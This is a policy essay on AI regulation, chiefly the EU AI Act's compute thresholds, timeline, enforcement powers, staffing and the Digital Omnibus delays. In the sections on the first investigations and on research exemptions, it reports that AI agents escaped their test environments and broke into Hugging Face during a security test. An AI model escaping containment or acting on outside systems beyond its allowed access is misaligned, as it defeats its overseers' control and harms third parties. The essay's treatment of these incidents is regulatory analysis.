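Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed falls to about a third each year. The table shows how much compute it would take in later years to match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, at that rate and at a faster one.

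| | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Time until the model falls below the EU threshold | 2 years 1 month | 1 year 3 months |

The equally capable model drops below the American threshold almost immediately. After two years, it is still just above the EU threshold if the computation needed to train it falls threefold a year, and well below it if the computation falls sixfold a year. If AI took over much of the research and the computation needed fell thirtyfold a year, the model would drop below the EU threshold in about eight months. Nobody has shown that progress will be that fast, but superhuman AI might well make it so.

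More efficient training does not exempt the leading companies from the rules, because they usually use the savings to build more capable models. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. OpenAI had found that it got more from the later stages of training than from a bigger first stage. Epoch expected the decline to be temporary.

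In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had warned about such a change early that year. Nearly every major AI law was written on the assumption that models improve mainly through larger initial training runs. "Reasoning" models get part of their ability from the compute they use while working on each answer, but the AI Act's threshold counts only training compute. California's law helps by counting later rounds of training, but it also leaves out the compute used in answering. Caputo's broader concern that initial training runs might stop growing looks less pressing if Epoch's projection of 200 models above the threshold is roughly right.

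Developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, make the problem worse. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were about three months behind the best closed models on average. If the gap is still that small, requiring a leading company to guard a dangerous ability may delay its spread by only a few months, unless the rules also bind whoever publishes the open version. The AI Act binds such developers, wherever they are based, if their models pose systemic risk. But the European Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a foreign laboratory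 with no European business.

### Following the frontier or following the danger

How a lawmaker should update a compute threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, but one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient. The complaint that 10^26 FLOP will soon cover 200 models is based on the first purpose, and the complaint that small models will escape is based on the second.

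The AI Act mostly applies its systemic-risk rules to the most advanced models. The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Suppose a model in 2026 is the first that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and by 2029 dozens of ordinary models can do so. Under the first part of this definition, the 2029 models might have no special duties, even though the amateur could do as much damage as before. The second part might let the Commission cover them, but then it would have to supervise dozens of developers.

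A rule that follows the frontier can still help if it buys time. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could use the three years to screen their orders better, and governments could stockpile vaccines. A rule that follows the danger lasts longer but eventually covers small firms and individuals, which raises the problem of personal liberty that Ball and Ramakrishnan could not fully solve.

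### How defenders of general rules answer

Defenders of general laws reply that officials can revise a threshold without writing a new law. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act lists more efficient training and hardware as reasons for a change. According to Maldonado, California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

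In the United States, an agency can update a regulation much faster than Congress can amend a statute, but courts can strike down the regulation on grounds that don't apply to statutes. *Legal Considerations* describes a compromise in which Congress writes a broad definition and tells an agency to fill in and update the details.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. A panel of 60 independent experts can prompt the Commission to do so. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert from the panel needs only a simple majority and allows the Commission to demand documents and evaluate the model. This addresses the case of the start-up in the table above, provided that someone notices the company.

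Others prefer to measure the company, partly because a company's spending does not fall when training becomes more efficient. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on the abilities that matter for catastrophic risk and update it regularly. This is the most accurate approach in principle, but it requires the tests that are hardest to build.

The best reply is that crossing a threshold usually means a developer has to test its model and report on it, so covering a safe model costs much less than missing a dangerous one. Suppose these duties cost $5 million per model and, when a model is dangerous, lower the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. The duties are then worth $1 billion for each dangerous model, so it makes sense to apply them to any model with more than a one in 200 chance of being dangerous. If 200 models crossed the threshold and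 five were dangerous, the duties would cost $1 billion and be worth $5 billion.

This argument justifies a generous threshold only if the duties work, which depends partly on officials reading what developers send them. An agency with the staff to study ten models closely would learn less about each if it had to supervise 200. The argument also doesn't apply to a ban or a long pause, where wrongly covering a harmless model costs far more than $5 million.

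### The AI Act's slow start

The AI Act's history shows how easily technology can overtake a general law. The Commission's first proposal sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, from prohibited to minimal. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and did not fit any of them, because a system with no specific purpose cannot be classified by its use (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). General-purpose models were among the most controversial subjects in the talks, and negotiators settled on separate rules for them in December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

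| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| July 2026 | Amendments delay the duties on high-risk uses |
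| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to investigate and fine model developers |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products such as medical devices |

Europe therefore had no enforceable rules on such models until three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, even though a suitable law was already under negotiation.

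The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document how it built the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's guidelines apply these duties to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP systems would stay above this lower threshold for more than six years. But the basic duties do not include testing for dangerous abilities.

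Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most leading Western laboratories have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, though Meta has not, according to Euronews (2026).

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, it can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €30 billion, that is €900 million. If the Commission had a one in three chance of proving a violation, the expected fine would be at most €300 million, which might not deter the company from rushing out a more valuable model. The threat of having the model removed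 from the European market would be a stronger deterrent.

### The first investigations

By 26 August 2026, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered testing by outsiders, monitoring after release, and security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

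On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions about their agents' break-ins, asking how many there had been, which models were responsible and which incidents had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon why it was asking, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

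Her account supports both critics and defenders. A legal duty to report did not give the regulator complete information, because companies cannot report what they have not noticed. But the Commission could ask follow-up questions that the companies had to answer, whereas the Australian government had to rely on what OpenAI chose to tell it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, so a large fine would also strain relations with the United States.

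### Whether the Act covers research

The Commission could lose such a case because the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing on products not yet on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore does not cover the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, Europe's general law has the same gap as a sector law, because its duties would start only once there was a product.

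Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI testing group Apollo Research, sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally, and treats the exemption for AI used solely for research as the main difficulty. A company that has an unreleased model write its software is using it for business as well as studying it, so much of what AI companies do with their own models may fall outside the exemption.

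The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case because they were taking part in a security test and a research model was mainly responsible. The Commission's better argument is that the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on the question. Lawmakers could settle it with an amendment stating that the exemption ends when a model acts on computers outside the company.

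### Staff and self-reporting

A central regulator pools expertise, but the AI Office has little so far. Before its powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, about one for each of the more than 30 companies to question. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the Swiss group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

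Pour Demain was also among the groups behind an open letter to European leaders in November, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Compute is easy to verify with access to a developer's records, but without it officials would have to estimate compute from the developer's chips and electricity use.

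### Delays and medical devices

The Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk uses. Rules for fields such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing had been due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, will apply from 2 August 2028. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

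The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule. One office enforces them against a few dozen companies, while the high-risk rules need standards for many fields and working authorities in every member country. This is only one case, but it suggests a general law is easier to put into effect when it regulates model developers than when it sets requirements for every use.

A company that sells an eye-disease program such as IDx-DR in Europe must already satisfy the EU's medical device rules. From August 2028 it will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. It can combine the paperwork for both laws. However, the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so someone who knows about eye disease still has to decide whether that means 85% sensitivity or 95%. A duty to make a program's decisions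 explainable may help a doctor who has time to read an explanation, but it would be of little use when a car has to brake immediately.

The EU will rely heavily on sector regulators to enforce the AI Act. Member countries can put existing agencies in charge of enforcing the high-risk rules in their own fields, and many probably will. The Act gives little guidance on how agencies within a country should coordinate, so two of them could interpret the same requirement differently.

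The delay creates another gap. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the new dates comes under the rules only if its maker significantly changes its design afterwards. A company could therefore avoid the rules by launching early and not making large updates. Few companies could do this for long, because developers improve AI products so often, but the rule might discourage some improvements that would make a product safer.

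The amendments also show that a general law can respond to a new problem. They added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent or images of child sexual abuse. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, they became law eight months later, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a system's ability to make such images is not enough to break the law. A developer breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without adequate safeguards. By combining a capability test with a duty of care, lawmakers avoided banning every image generator. The same approach could work for models that can write code for cyberattacks, if officials could judge the safeguards.

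If the training required for an ability fell thirtyfold a year, it would drop below the EU threshold in eight months. Legislation usually takes longer than that, so the Commission would need to use its faster power to change the threshold.

### Costs and benefits so far

Most figures on the AI Act's costs are forecasts. In 2021 the Commission estimated that, for a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 and checking that compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's price. Businesses have complained of much heavier burdens, but nobody can yet measure the cost of duties that do not apply until 2027. The Commission also made its estimate before negotiators changed the text and added the rules on general-purpose models.

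The benefits are no easier to measure. The duties on developers had applied for almost a year when agents broke into Hugging Face, and they did not prevent the break-in. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone, so that year is better evidence about rules without penalties than about the Act as it now stands. So far the main benefit is information. The AI Office has received incident reports and answers from companies on three continents, and on 9 October it convened its expert panel to discuss models that escape control. The Commission has not reported using that information to stop a dangerous practice.

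Researchers will also struggle to separate the Act's effects from other changes in AI. Bennear could compare American states with and without required plans for toxic chemicals, but the AI Act applies in every EU country at once. The delays have accidentally created one opportunity for comparison, because AI in hiring and credit will come under the high-risk rules eight months before AI in medical devices, toys and lifts.
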